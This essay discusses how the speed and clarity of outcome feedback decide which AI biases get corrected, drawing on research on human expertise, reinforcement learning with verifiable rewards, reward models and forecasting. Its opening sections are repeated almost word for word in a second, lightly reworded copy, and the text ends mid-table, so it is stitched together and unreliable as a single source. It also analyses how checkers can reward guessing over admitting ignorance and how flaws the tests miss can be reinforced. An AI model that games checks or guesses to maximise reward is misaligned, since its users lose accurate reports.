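# How the speed of outcome feedback affects which AI errors get corrected

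## What the claim says and where it comes from

Outcome feedback is information about a decision's results that lets someone judge whether the decision was right. A programmer gets it when a program crashes, and a forecaster who predicted rain gets it when the afternoon stays dry. Psychologists have long studied whether and how people learn from such information. The same question now arises for AI systems, which make errors in writing software, screening job applicants and advising on policy.

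The errors that matter here are biases. A bias is a systematic error, one that leans the same way across many cases. Demographic bias, such as marking down applicants from one ethnic group, is only one kind. A model that always underestimates how long a repair will take has a bias too, and so does a model that rates long answers above equally good short ones. Averaging does not remove a bias, as it does ordinary scatter. Write the error on a single case as

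*e* = *b* + *ε*

where *b* is the constant lean and *ε* is scatter that averages out to zero. Suppose the lean is 3 points and the scatter has a standard deviation of 10. Over 100 independent cases the scatter in the average shrinks to about 1 point (10 divided by √100), and the lean is still 3. If a thousand firms run the same model, *b* is the same for all of them, so pooling their decisions does not cancel it either. That is a shared error.

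The claim is that AI systems lose their biases fairly soon in work where the outcome of each decision is known quickly and clearly, as when code fails or a forecast resolves, but keep them where outcomes are slow to appear, hidden or disputed, as in hiring, policy and questions of value.

When a coding assistant writes a function that fails on an empty list, the user runs the program, it crashes within seconds, and the error message shows which line failed. The assistant's developer can also use the same check in training. By contrast, a hiring screener might read 1,000 applications, pass 50 to a manager, and score people who took five years out of work too low. Some good candidates would then be among the 950 it rejected, and the firm would never hear of them again. If the 50 do well, the firm may reasonably think the screener works.

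### Conditions for learning from experience

The explanation comes from research on human experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition was often very good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both concluded that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, where the cues available at the time have a stable relationship to what happens next, and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

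They call the regularity of an environment its validity. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses. So does a newborn with an infection. Nurses in one intensive care unit could spot infected infants before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. There are almost no such signs of a single stock's future price, because any public information that predicted it would already have moved the current price.

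Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review of expertise across occupations by the psychologist James Shanteau. He found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think this "fractionated expertise" is the rule. It suggests that the claim about AI should apply task by task. A model's arithmetic errors could be corrected while the same model's errors in judging character remain.

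Fast feedback is not enough for skill, because outcomes must also be predictable. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat feedback and predictability as separate limits on what anyone can learn. Weather forecasters have both, since they use reliable cues and find out within a day whether it rained. In a 1977 study they cite, it rained on 90 per cent of the occasions when forecasters had given a 90 per cent chance of rain. A stock trader sees new prices all day but still can't learn to predict the next change, because there is almost nothing to learn.

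Feedback may still be enough to remove a bias, so in this respect the claim about AI depends on weaker conditions than Kahneman and Klein set. Someone who gives heads a 70 per cent chance on each of 100 flips of a fair coin will see about 50 heads, 20 fewer than forecast. That gap is about four times what chance would usually produce, so they can learn to say 50 per cent, even though they still can't predict any single flip.

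Clear feedback can also mislead. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgement, introduced the term "wicked" for environments in which experience tends to teach the wrong lesson, in contrast to "kind" ones. One of his examples, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

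Writers differ on whether delay alone makes an environment wicked. Larrick and Feiler include delay among the causes, along with distortion and ambiguity, and give the example of emergency physicians, who see the immediate result of a treatment but little of what happens later. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, a 2015 paper, instead calls an environment kind when the information a person learns from closely matches the situation in which they apply it, and wicked when it does not. On that definition, a complete record could be kind even if it arrived two years late, and an instant but selective record would be wicked. I think the second definition is more useful for AI because it leaves open how much of the problem is due to the speed of feedback.

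## What the claim says and where it comes from

Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a decision, which someone can use to judge whether the decision was right. A programmer gets it when a program crashes, and a forecaster who predicted rain gets it when the afternoon stays dry. Psychologists have long studied whether and how people learn from such information. The same question now arises for AI systems, which make errors when they write software, screen job applicants and advise on policy.

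The errors that matter here are biases. A bias is a systematic error, one that leans the same way across many cases. Demographic bias, such as marking down applicants from one ethnic group, is only one kind. A model that always underestimates how long a repair will take has a bias too, and so does a model that rates long answers above equally good short ones. Averaging removes ordinary scatter but leaves a bias in place. Write the error on a single case as

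*e* = *b* + *ε*

where *b* is the constant lean and *ε* is scatter that averages out to zero. Suppose the lean is 3 points and the scatter has a standard deviation of 10. Over 100 independent cases the scatter in the average shrinks to about 1 point (10 divided by √100), and the lean is still 3. If a thousand firms run the same model, *b* is the same for all of them, so pooling their decisions does not cancel it either. That is a shared error.

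The claim is that AI systems lose their biases fairly soon in work where the outcome of each decision is known quickly and clearly, as when code fails or a forecast resolves, but keep them where outcomes are slow, unseen or disputed, as in hiring, policy and questions of value.

When a coding assistant writes a function that fails on an empty list, the program crashes within seconds of the user running it, and the error message gives the line number. The assistant's developer can also build the same check into training. A hiring screener's mistakes can be harder to notice. If a screener reads 1,000 applications, passes 50 to a manager, and undervalues people who took five years out of work, some good candidates are among the 950 it turned away, and the firm never hears of them again. The 50 may do well, so the firm may reasonably think the screener works.

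### Conditions for learning from experience

The explanation comes from research on human experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition was often very good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which the cues available at the time have a stable relationship to what happens next. It also needs adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

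They call the regularity of an environment its validity. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and so does a newborn with an infection. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infected infants before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. There are almost no such signs for the future price of a single stock, because any public information that predicted it would already have changed the current price.

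Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review of expertise across occupations by the psychologist James Shanteau. He found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think this "fractionated expertise" is the rule. If AI systems are similar, the claim should apply to each task separately, so a model could stop making arithmetic errors but still misjudge character.

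A task can give fast feedback and still be too unpredictable for people to become skilled at it. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat feedback and predictability as separate limits on what anyone can learn. Weather forecasters have reliable cues and know within a day whether it rained. In a 1977 study, it rained on 90 per cent of the occasions when forecasters had given it a 90 per cent chance. A stock trader sees new prices all day but still can't learn to predict the next change, because there is almost no pattern to learn.

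Feedback may still be enough to remove a bias, and in this respect the claim about AI requires less than Kahneman and Klein do. Nobody can learn to predict a fair coin, but someone who gives heads a 70 per cent chance on each of 100 flips will see about 50 heads, give or take 5. They can learn from that 20-point gap to say 50 per cent, which removes the bias from their forecasts even though the forecasts still show no skill.

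Clear feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked" for environments where people tend to learn the wrong lesson from experience, as opposed to "kind" ones. One of his examples, retold by Kahneman and Klein, is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

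Larrick and Feiler include delay, along with distortion and ambiguity, among the things that make a learning environment wicked. They give the example of emergency physicians, who see the immediate result of a treatment but little of what happens later. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, a 2015 paper, instead calls an environment kind when the information a person learns from closely matches the situation in which they apply it, and wicked when it does not. By that definition, an environment could be kind even if a complete record of outcomes took two years to arrive, and would be wicked if the record were instant but selective. The 2015 definition is probably more useful for AI systems, because it leaves open how much of the problem comes from slow feedback.

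Hogarth had earlier worked with Hillel Einhorn on why people with poor judgement stay so sure of it, and in 1978 they published a model of how confidence grows and survives. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) later explained in *Behavioral Decision Theory* that people usually see only the outcomes of the options they chose, and that several things besides good judgement can make those outcomes look good. Suppose a recruiter with worthless judgement hires ten people from a pool in which 70 per cent of applicants would do well. About seven will succeed. If the firm's training raises the success rate to 80 per cent, she will see about eight successes and have good reason to feel confident. A company selling an equally worthless screening model could show its clients the same figure.

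Their other example is a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip better, and he takes the tips as proof. He could test his belief by serving some of the promising tables badly and some of the others well, but this would cost him money if he were right. He may therefore be unwilling to try it, even if he understands that his service could be affecting the tips.

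Even people sometimes keep making an error after good feedback, so the simple form of the claim, that good feedback makes errors go away, is too strong. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could foretell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he still felt convinced. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) gave laboratory subjects repeated feedback on a problem that invites base-rate neglect, the habit of overlooking how common something is, and the subjects' suboptimal behaviour persisted.

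### Speed and the other things feedback needs

Speed is the easiest property of feedback to notice, and it tends to get credit for the effects of other properties. A crash gives fast feedback, but that feedback is also visible, points to the code that caused the crash, concerns something the user cares about, does not depend on the assistant's own opinion of the code, and reaches someone who can act on it. Feedback can lack any one of these properties and still have the rest.

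Feedback requires someone to observe the outcome. In *When to Consult Your Intuition*, Klein recalls turning down a candidate who became a star working for someone else. He happened to hear about it, but employers usually don't. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are recorded. The hot stove effect is a related problem, in which a learner avoids whatever once looked bad, gathers no further evidence about it, and so never discovers when it has underestimated something.

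The outcome must also be attributable to the decision. When a policy results from forty choices by a dozen people and the economy improves, working out which choice helped is a credit assignment problem. Confidently reaching the wrong answer is called superstitious learning. The measure must also be valid. Clicks, ratings and first-month performance are available quickly, but each is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that matters more and takes longer to observe.

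Independence is harder to see from the outside. The typhoid physician's outcomes were real, but his own hands had produced them. An AI system that grades another's work can fail differently, by sharing its blind spot and approving the error. Even a sound verdict has to reach someone with the power and a reason to change the system. Competition is supposed to supply the reason. Detection latency, the time between an error's first deployment and when someone can show that it exists, also matters here.

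Rough arithmetic shows how differently delay and the other properties behave. Let *D* be the delay in days before an outcome can arrive, *n* the number of errors of one kind that a system makes each day, and *c* the chance that any single error ends in a correction. That chance is the product of five others: that someone observes the outcome, attributes it correctly, measures the right thing, judges it independently and gets the news to a person who acts. If each error is a fresh chance, the expected time to correction is roughly

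*T* = *D* + 1/(*n* × *c*)

If each of the five steps succeeds half the time, *c* is 1/32. If the system also makes 20 such errors a day, correction takes about 1.6 days with no delay. With a 90-day delay it takes about 92 days, and the system makes some 1,800 further errors during the delay. But if any one of the five steps has no chance of succeeding, the correction never comes, even with no delay.

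The formula overestimates the chance of correction because it treats each error as an independent chance of detection. A screener always hides the outcomes of the people it rejects, so a thousand wrong rejections may be no more likely to reveal the problem than one. Delay also does more harm than the formula assumes if the developer replaces the model before the outcome arrives, because the feedback then applies to a model no longer in use.

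### Where the comparison with human experts breaks

Part of the comparison between human learners and algorithms holds well, because the two have similar requirements. Kahneman and Klein write that building a useful algorithm requires, among other things, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

Algorithms have an advantage over human judges where the cues are weak. In a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, statistical methods beat human judges in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to low-validity environments, where an algorithm can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. That consistency also means that a biased algorithm applies its bias to everyone.

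The larger difference is that a nurse learns from the infants she treats, while a language model usually does not learn from its own deployment. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it. A coding agent can read an error message and repair the program it is working on, but the next session starts from the same model with the same tendencies, unless someone has stored a note for it. Recommendation systems that operators retrain often on fresh data are one exception.

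Correction therefore depends on the developer, who has to learn of the error, reproduce it, change the training data or the instructions or add a filter, test the result and release a new version. The outcome often occurs somewhere else, at a customer's firm or in an applicant's later career, and the customer may have no reason to report it. Kahneman and Klein wanted people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement, and warned that operators grow passive once it makes the decisions.

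Medical training is perhaps a better comparison than the ward. Larrick and Feiler describe how a profession pools experience, tests it and passes it on, so no student has to work out every treatment from scratch. A developer does something similar, potentially on a much larger scale, since it can gather outcomes from every copy of a model if customers supply them. Once the developer has a fix, it can send it to every copy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems can be copied for the price of computing power and updated far more quickly than people can learn skills.

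Pooling can also preserve errors, as when physicians taught one another bloodletting for centuries. Larrick and Feiler argue that collectives learn partly because their members do different things, which lets others compare the results and copy the best. Recruiters with different prejudices provide at least some basis for comparison, but almost none remains if copies of one screener replace them all. A single correction can then reach everybody, but the need for it is harder to notice.

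### Why persistence matters for shared errors

A shared error that lasts for years, rather than being fixed in a week, can shape who gets hired or which policies look sensible across a whole economy, and the people affected need some way to push back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual ways of pushing back could weaken. They say economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. In one of their examples, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

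They also argue that losses of influence in one system would spread to the others and could end in permanent disempowerment. The argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, and it does not measure whether any of this feedback has weakened so far. It also doesn't depend on AI systems sharing a bias, so it applies to shared errors more narrowly. If employers and governments come to depend less on the people a biased system harms, they have less reason to fix it when those people complain, even when the evidence of harm is plain.

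## Training on answers a program can check

Code and mathematics are the best cases for the claim, because a program can check each answer during training, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a customer to report an error. The program might run unit tests on code or compare a number with a known solution. Researchers call training on the results of these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

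### One round of training

A round starts with a prompt, such as a maths problem whose answer the developer already has. The model writes several answers, with enough randomness that they differ. A program reads the final result in each one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The aim of training is to maximise

*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)]

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a prompt, *y* for an answer to it, *R* for the reward, and E for the average over prompts and answers. On a single prompt, *J* is just the chance that an answer passes. Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from the version they started with.

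One common method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each answer against the others to the same prompt. *OR Else* (2026) traces it to DeepSeekMath, a maths model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which later trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in a similar way at larger scale. The score for answer *i* is its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

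Suppose the model writes eight answers and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25, so before scaling, the two that passed have advantages of +0.75 and the six that failed have −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives +1.73 and −0.58. The update then makes answers like the first two more likely and answers like the other six less likely, in proportion to these numbers, without anyone having to work out what was wrong with the six.

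The scaling matters when errors are rare. If seven of the eight answers pass, the single failure gets an advantage of about −2.65, over four times the size of each failure's advantage in the first group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

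### Errors that get no correction

When all eight answers pass, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting all the advantages to zero, and the rewards then cause no update. For example, suppose the task is to sort customers by surname and all eight programs put accented names in the wrong place. If none of the tests includes an accent, all eight programs pass and training doesn't correct the error.

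A flaw that the tests miss can also survive in a mixed group. In the earlier group, two of the eight answers passed. If one passing answer and three failing ones share such a flaw, their unscaled advantages add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, so on balance training neither encourages nor discourages the flaw. If both passing answers and two failing ones share it, the sum is +1 and training makes the flaw more common. Every token of an answer also gets the same advantage, so a wrong step in a solution that happens to end in the right number gets as much credit as the correct steps.

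The claim is harder to defend when all eight answers fail. The checker correctly reports eight errors within seconds, but the advantages are zero again because no answer in the group scores higher than the rest, so the model may go on making the same error. One remedy is to add a correct answer to the group. *EmoGavel* (2026) does this when training a model on preferences about emotion. Another is to give partial credit. If the reward is the share of ten unit tests that a program passes, a program that passes seven earns a higher reward than one that passes three, even though both are broken.

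Useful groups also become scarcer as the model improves. If each answer passes with probability *p*, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one pass and one failure takes on average

1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1

answers. That is 3 when *p* is 0.5, and about 100 when *p* is 0.99. During the training runs in *DAPO* (2025), the number of prompts that the model always got right kept rising. *DAPO* therefore drops the prompts that always pass or always fail, and keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch has mixed results. The model has to write extra answers to fill each batch this way, but every prompt in the batch then contributes to the update. The surname-sorting prompt would be among those that *DAPO* drops.

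All this assumes that the checker is accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that random checker mistakes only narrow the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers, but mistakes that depend on an answer's content can leave a bias.

### Reward models

Most of what people ask a language model for has no answer key. No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, so developers train a reward model, which is a model that learns from human preferences to score answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer fits scores that predict their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with the same title as the textbook, describe the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

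P(people prefer answer *a* to answer *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b))

Here *r*ₐ and *r*_b are the two scores. If they are equal, the prediction is 50 per cent, and if *r*ₐ is one point higher, it is 73 per cent. The developer then uses the score in place of the checker's 0 or 1, and the rest of the training can stay much the same.

The same formula carries any bias in people's choices into the scores. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. The scores that best fit their choices give the longer answer a bonus of about 0.41 points, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. Training on those scores pushes the model towards longer answers on every prompt.

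A checker and a reward model can both score an answer as soon as the model being trained has written it. So if the two methods correct different errors, the reason is more likely to be what they measure than how fast they give feedback. A checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs it, while a reward model predicts which answer people would pick.

People also disagree about which answers are better, but the standard formula assumes that everyone who compares them has the same preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that this assumption can distort the scores. A developer could aim for the average preference, fit separate scores for different groups, or look for a compromise that no group strongly dislikes. More comparisons would make any of these estimates more precise, but the developer would still have to choose which one to use.

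### The argument that progress follows checkability

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: there is an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the answer's real quality, and the score can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

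Speed is only one of the five conditions. The fourth rules out tests that miss the accented names, and the fifth is the partial credit that allows training to use a group of eight failures. People can create some of these conditions in advance by preparing an answer key or writing thorough tests.

Wei's law is about what AI systems can learn to do. Applying it to biases requires the further assumption that the check penalises the errors people care about. A model could become excellent at passing tests and still write code that mishandles accented names.

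Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025) explains why developers value automatic checking so much. If people mark every attempt, the developer can only train on as many attempts as it can pay them to mark, and hard problems need expensive specialists. When a program does the marking instead, the main limit is computing power.

Toner also separates tasks that are easy to verify from tasks that have a definite answer. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a particular substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes an experiment. A forecast also has a definite answer, but no one can check it until the event. A poem that must meet specific constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether it meets them. Fast, clear feedback can therefore be available for part of a creative task but not for a factual question.

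She asked where else developers could mark hard problems automatically, and how far the gains from automatically marked tasks would spread to others. Her best guess was that automatic marking would reach some new areas but remain a small proportion of what people want AI to do, and that the gains would spread enough that small, hand-picked sets of examples could teach models much of the rest. If she is right about the spread, slow or hidden outcomes matter less than the claim suggests, because a model could learn good judgement from maths and code and apply it to policy.

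### A controlled test of how far the gains spread

Comparisons between training with a checker and training with a reward model usually change both the prompts and the rewards. The model trained with a checker gets maths problems, and the one trained with a reward model gets ordinary conversation, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and rewards separately in *Where and What to Reward?*.

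The researchers started each main run from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with no conversational training, and used 5,000 prompts. Some runs used competition maths problems, some used questions from several subjects, mostly science and engineering, and others used chat prompts, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The maths problems and subject questions had reference answers, so the researchers could train on them with either a checker or a reward model. The chat prompts had no reference answers, so the researchers could train on them only with the reward model. The reward model was never given a reference answer in any run.

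In this training, the model wrote one answer per prompt instead of a group, and a second network estimated the expected reward. An answer's advantage depended on how far its reward exceeded that estimate. The reward for an answer that always passes would soon stop exceeding the estimate, so the problem of the missing accents remains.

The scores in the table are percentages. MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition maths problems, and AIME is the harder of the two. HumanEval tests programming. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares the model's answers to open-ended requests with those from versions of GPT-4.

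| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
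| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checked maths raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 4.3 to 29.9, so the gains spread beyond maths. But training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2. More checked data didn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3. This supports the part of the claim that training on checked answers leaves weaknesses in work no program can check.

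Part of the rise to 29.9 may have come from the model learning to finish its answers. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit before training, compared with 3 per cent after training on checked maths. Yin and colleagues also repeated some of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions. Checked maths raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1. A larger Qwen model showed a gap similar to the first model's, scoring 35.6 with checked maths and 63.6 with chat prompts and the reward model.

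The maths results fit the claim less well. Chat training nearly matched training on maths with a checker, scoring 79.2 against 79.8 on MATH500, even though only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The share of problems that the model got wrong through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 per cent to 19.6 with the checker and 20.0 with chat. Training with the checker did better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3 against 11.7 on AIME. Still, most of the improvement did not require feedback during this stage of training on whether the model's mathematics was right.

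Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness during its own training. The people who chose between answers may sometimes have known which one was right. If so, information about correctness did reach the model, but earlier and indirectly. The model may also have been able to do most of the mathematics already. Chat training on only 1,000 prompts produced more than half of the total gain on MATH500, raising the score to 76.4, while the AlpacaEval score kept rising, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000.

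The open-ended scores need more caution because they measure an AI judge's preferences, which may resemble the reward model's. The main judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When the researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the score for checked maths fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the score for chat training from 61.2 to 21.9. Chat training still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13. It also still led on Arena-Hard, by 77.0 to 62.8, after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting.

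Neither score measures bias directly. A model could win more comparisons and still lean the same way on every question about immigration, and Yin and colleagues warn that training on a reward model can amplify social biases in its data. The experiment used small models that answered one message at a time, without extended reasoning. Only one of the main runs was repeated with a different random seed.

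### How much of the improvement is real

Even on tasks a program can check, some of the reported gains come from how developers measure them. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested published models under matched conditions. On the 2024 AIME exam, the score of one small model, Open-RS3-1.5B, fell from a reported 46.7 per cent to 30.9, and another model's fell from 39.3 to 31.5. But a 32-billion-parameter model from *DAPO* scored slightly higher than its developers had reported. On an exam this short, random seeds and sampling settings alone can change a score by 3 to 5 points.

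A common problem is that developers give the trained model more tries than the original. Results from Yin and colleagues show how much the number of tries matters. With one try at each AIME problem, training on checked maths nearly doubled the share the model solved, from 7.7 to 14.3 per cent. With 32 tries, the original model solved 33.3 per cent at least once and the trained one 38.9 per cent. Much of the gain seems to come from the model becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. This fits the training method, which has nothing to reinforce unless at least one answer in a group passes. Tu and colleagues also cite work in which longer training produced solutions that the original model did not reach, so training may not always be limited to problems the original could sometimes solve.

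Old test questions can also turn up in a model's training data. Tu and colleagues showed models only the first 80 per cent of each problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen3-14B-Base gave the right final answer to 58 per cent of the MATH500 problems, but to none from the newer 2025 AIME. Yin and colleagues used smaller models from the same family, so their MATH500 scores may partly reflect memorisation. This is less of a concern for their Llama runs, where the checker and chat training also led to similar scores, 46.8 and 47.2.

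Training on checked answers may bias a model towards answering when it should admit that it doesn't know. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while saying "I don't know" has an expected reward of 0. The checker that Yin and colleagues used for their subject questions favoured guessing more strongly, since it gave 0 for a wrong answer but −0.5 when it could find no final answer. In a factual test reported by Tu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both models attempted, at 34.6 per cent against 27.5, but its accuracy on the extra questions it answered was modest.

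A developer could reduce this bias by changing the reward. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and admitting ignorance 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. But someone has to notice the problem first, because the model does well under the original scoring. Tu and colleagues still consider the method effective for tasks a program can check, and they recommend that developers report unanswered questions alongside accuracy.

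### Extending the method to uncheckable work

Many questions have a known answer that a simple program can't recognise, because people can word it in too many ways. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates the reward from the model's own probabilities instead. After the model reasons about the question, the training program replaces its final answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the model gives to each token of the reference answer. The reward is the average of those probabilities minus the average without the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the average from 0.40 to 0.55, the reward is 0.15.

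After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, its average on four general benchmarks rose from 44.9 to 56.1, compared with 54.7 for training with a rule-based checker. The method therefore works without a checker, with little or no loss in performance. But it still needs the reference answer, which a hiring firm doesn't have for the applicants it turned away.

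Developers can also reward something other than correctness. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for variety to the reward for accuracy. This lets training continue when all the answers in a group are equally accurate, because they can still differ in variety. The update then favours the answers that add variety, so it corrects a shared error only if the more varied answers happen to avoid it. In *EmoGavel*, an answer passes if it matches a preference in the training data, so if those preferences are biased, training rewards the model for sharing the bias.

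A more flexible approach is to have a language model mark each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Toner notes that a language model can mark almost anything, but that nothing guarantees its marks will match what people care about. Suppose a firm trains a hiring screener on a ten-point rubric that gives two points for continuous employment. Anyone who took five years out of work loses those points. The marks come back within seconds and may be consistent, so the screener learns to score these applicants lower, even though the rubric contains no information about how well they would have done the job.

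## Learning from forecasts that resolve later

Forecasting helps distinguish slow feedback from missing feedback. Someone who forecasts an election may wait months for the result, but the result is then public and clear, and the forecast usually didn't affect it. In the formula for the time to correction, election forecasts have a long delay *D*, but *c*, the chance that an error ends in a correction, can still be high. When an outcome never arrives, *c* is zero no matter how long the forecaster waits.

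### Scoring a probability

One outcome can't show that a 90 per cent forecast was wrong, because events with a 90 per cent chance sometimes fail to happen. Researchers therefore average a score over many events. A common choice is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives 90 per cent to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. Its average score is

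0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

If the model had given 70 per cent each time, it would have scored 0.21. Giving 50 per cent each time also scores 0.25, so the model's overconfidence cancelled the benefit of knowing that these events were likely.

More generally, if a share *q* of the events happen and the model always gives *p*, the average is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term, 0.21 here, comes from the unpredictability of the events. The second, 0.04, is the square of the model's bias of 0.2. As with the coin flips, feedback can remove only the bias.

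The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *y*, the average penalty in this example would be 0.42 for forecasts of 70 per cent and only 0.30 for forecasts of 100 per cent, so a model would learn to exaggerate. The log score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

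### Training on events that have already happened

A developer can avoid the wait by training on past events whose outcomes are hidden from the model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a collection of news articles to generate yes-or-no questions about what would happen after chosen cutoff dates. They gave the model they were training, Qwen3-32B, only articles published by the cutoff. A separate model, the resolver, used later articles to record whether each event had happened, without access to the forecasts. The events had taken days or weeks to resolve, but all the outcomes were available before training began.

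There were 5,120 training questions. The model made four forecasts for each, and a forecast's advantage was its log score minus the average for the four. Suppose the four forecasts are 90, 70, 60 and 40 per cent, and events of this kind happen 70 per cent of the time. The advantages are then:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
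|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.37 | −1.07 | −0.06 | +0.39 |
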